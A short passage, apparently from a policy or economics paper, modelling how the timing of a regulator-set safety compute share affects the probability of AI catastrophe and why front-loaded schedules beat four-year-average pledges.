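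In the model, the timing of the compute matters more than the uncertainty about productivity. A constant safety share of 14.8%, taken entirely from customers, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. For the same loss of service, the regulator could lower it to 52.1% by setting the share at 25.8% early on and letting it fall to 5% about three-tenths of the way through the capability range. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less when compute is diverted early because the models they would have used are weaker. A pledge that fixes only a four-year average gives a company no reason to start early, and one that leaves most of the compute to the last year reverses the better schedule.
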